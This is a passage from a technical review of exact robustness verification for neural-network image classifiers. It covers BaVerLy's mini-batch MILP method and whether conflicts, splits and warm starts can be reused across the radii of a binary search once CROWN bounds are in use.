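To measure the radius for a whole test set, a verifier can also share work between images. BaVerLy, a verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, does this at a fixed radius:

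1. Group images of the same class that switch similar neurons on and off.
2. Compute neuron limits for each image separately, up to a chosen middle layer.
3. Build one MILP for the remaining layers, with an on/off variable for each image that selects its limits.
4. If the solver finds no misclassification, all the images in the group are robust.
5. Otherwise, the variables show which image is suspect. Check it separately with MIPVerify, reusing its limits from the early layers, and continue with the rest of the group.

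BaVerLy remains exact because the separate check resolves every suspect image. On sets of 100 images, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify on each image. The largest gain cut the running time from 23.63 to 5.75 hours.

Grouping can also make verification slower. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, it becomes unstable for the group. In one test, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen enclosed each group in a single box at the input layer, and the verifier proved at most two images robust in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours.

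A binary search soon tests different images at different radii. BaVerLy's encoding could probably handle this, since each image enters the shared MILP with its own limits, but the tests used one radius per group. If all images in a group had to share a radius, grouping would be easiest in the first few queries, but CROWN and an attack already make most of those unnecessary.

### Whether reuse would still help with CROWN bounds

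Tighter bounds leave less work to reuse. Conflict reuse saved 26% of the time in Marabou, which propagates bounds at every node, while warm-starting saved up to 97% in SYMPHONY, which had no such bounds. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two systems differ in too many other ways, but it suggests that part of SYMPHONY's gain came from a weak baseline. Ugare and colleagues also tried warm-starting Gurobi, a much stronger commercial MILP solver, after changing a network, and found no significant speedup.

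CROWN would also interfere with SYMPHONY's reuse of bounds. In the MIPVerify encoding, the limits $l$ and $u$ multiply the on/off variables. If CROWN computes new limits for each radius, these coefficients change, and Bosman and colleagues note that saved bounds and cuts may then no longer be valid. The verifier can keep the old limits when the radius shrinks, though they are looser than new ones, but it has to replace them when the radius grows because they may be wrong.

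In the two-input example, keeping old limits gives worse bounds than recomputing them near the top of the tree, but the old splits are still useful. Suppose the verifier has tested radius 1.2, where both neurons have limits of −2.4 and 2.4. Before any splits, the saved formula for the margin at a smaller radius $r$ is $-0.4-r$, which is negative at every radius. A new CROWN run gives $2-3r$, which proves robustness at 0.6. But if the saved tree has split both neurons, the smallest bound among its four branches is $2-2r$, which proves robustness at 0.8, where a new CROWN run gives −0.4.

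The natural combination is therefore to keep the splits, keep the conflicts when the radius shrinks, and compute new limits with CROWN. This would help most on queries that need a large tree even with tight bounds, which are usually those near the true radius. None of these experiments tested the combination. If the verifier has to call a SAT solver for each branch, it may also be harder to run efficiently on a graphics card, where α,β-CROWN bounds many branches at once.

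### Starting from a relaxation or from an earlier exact run

Before the first exact query, a relaxation such as CROWN can provide a lower bound that narrows the range of radii to search. GeoCert's Lipschitz term and LayerCert's half-space help within a single search. All three are quick to compute, and none depends on an earlier query finishing. But CROWN's bound gives no further help once the binary search is testing radii well above it.

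A query can reuse results only from earlier exact runs, so reuse cannot speed up the first query. These results become more useful as the search goes on, because successive radii get closer together and their search trees are likely to become more similar. The later queries also tend to be the slowest.

An attack that lowers the upper end of the search can also leave fewer conflicts to reuse. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.05, for example, skips the non-robust queries at 0.2 and 0.1, whose conflicts would have been valid for every later query. The loss is probably small, since the verifier would have found adversarial examples quickly at those radii and recorded few conflicts. Conflicts from a query just above the true radius are likely to be more useful, because the verifier may have to rule out many cases before it finds an adversarial example there.
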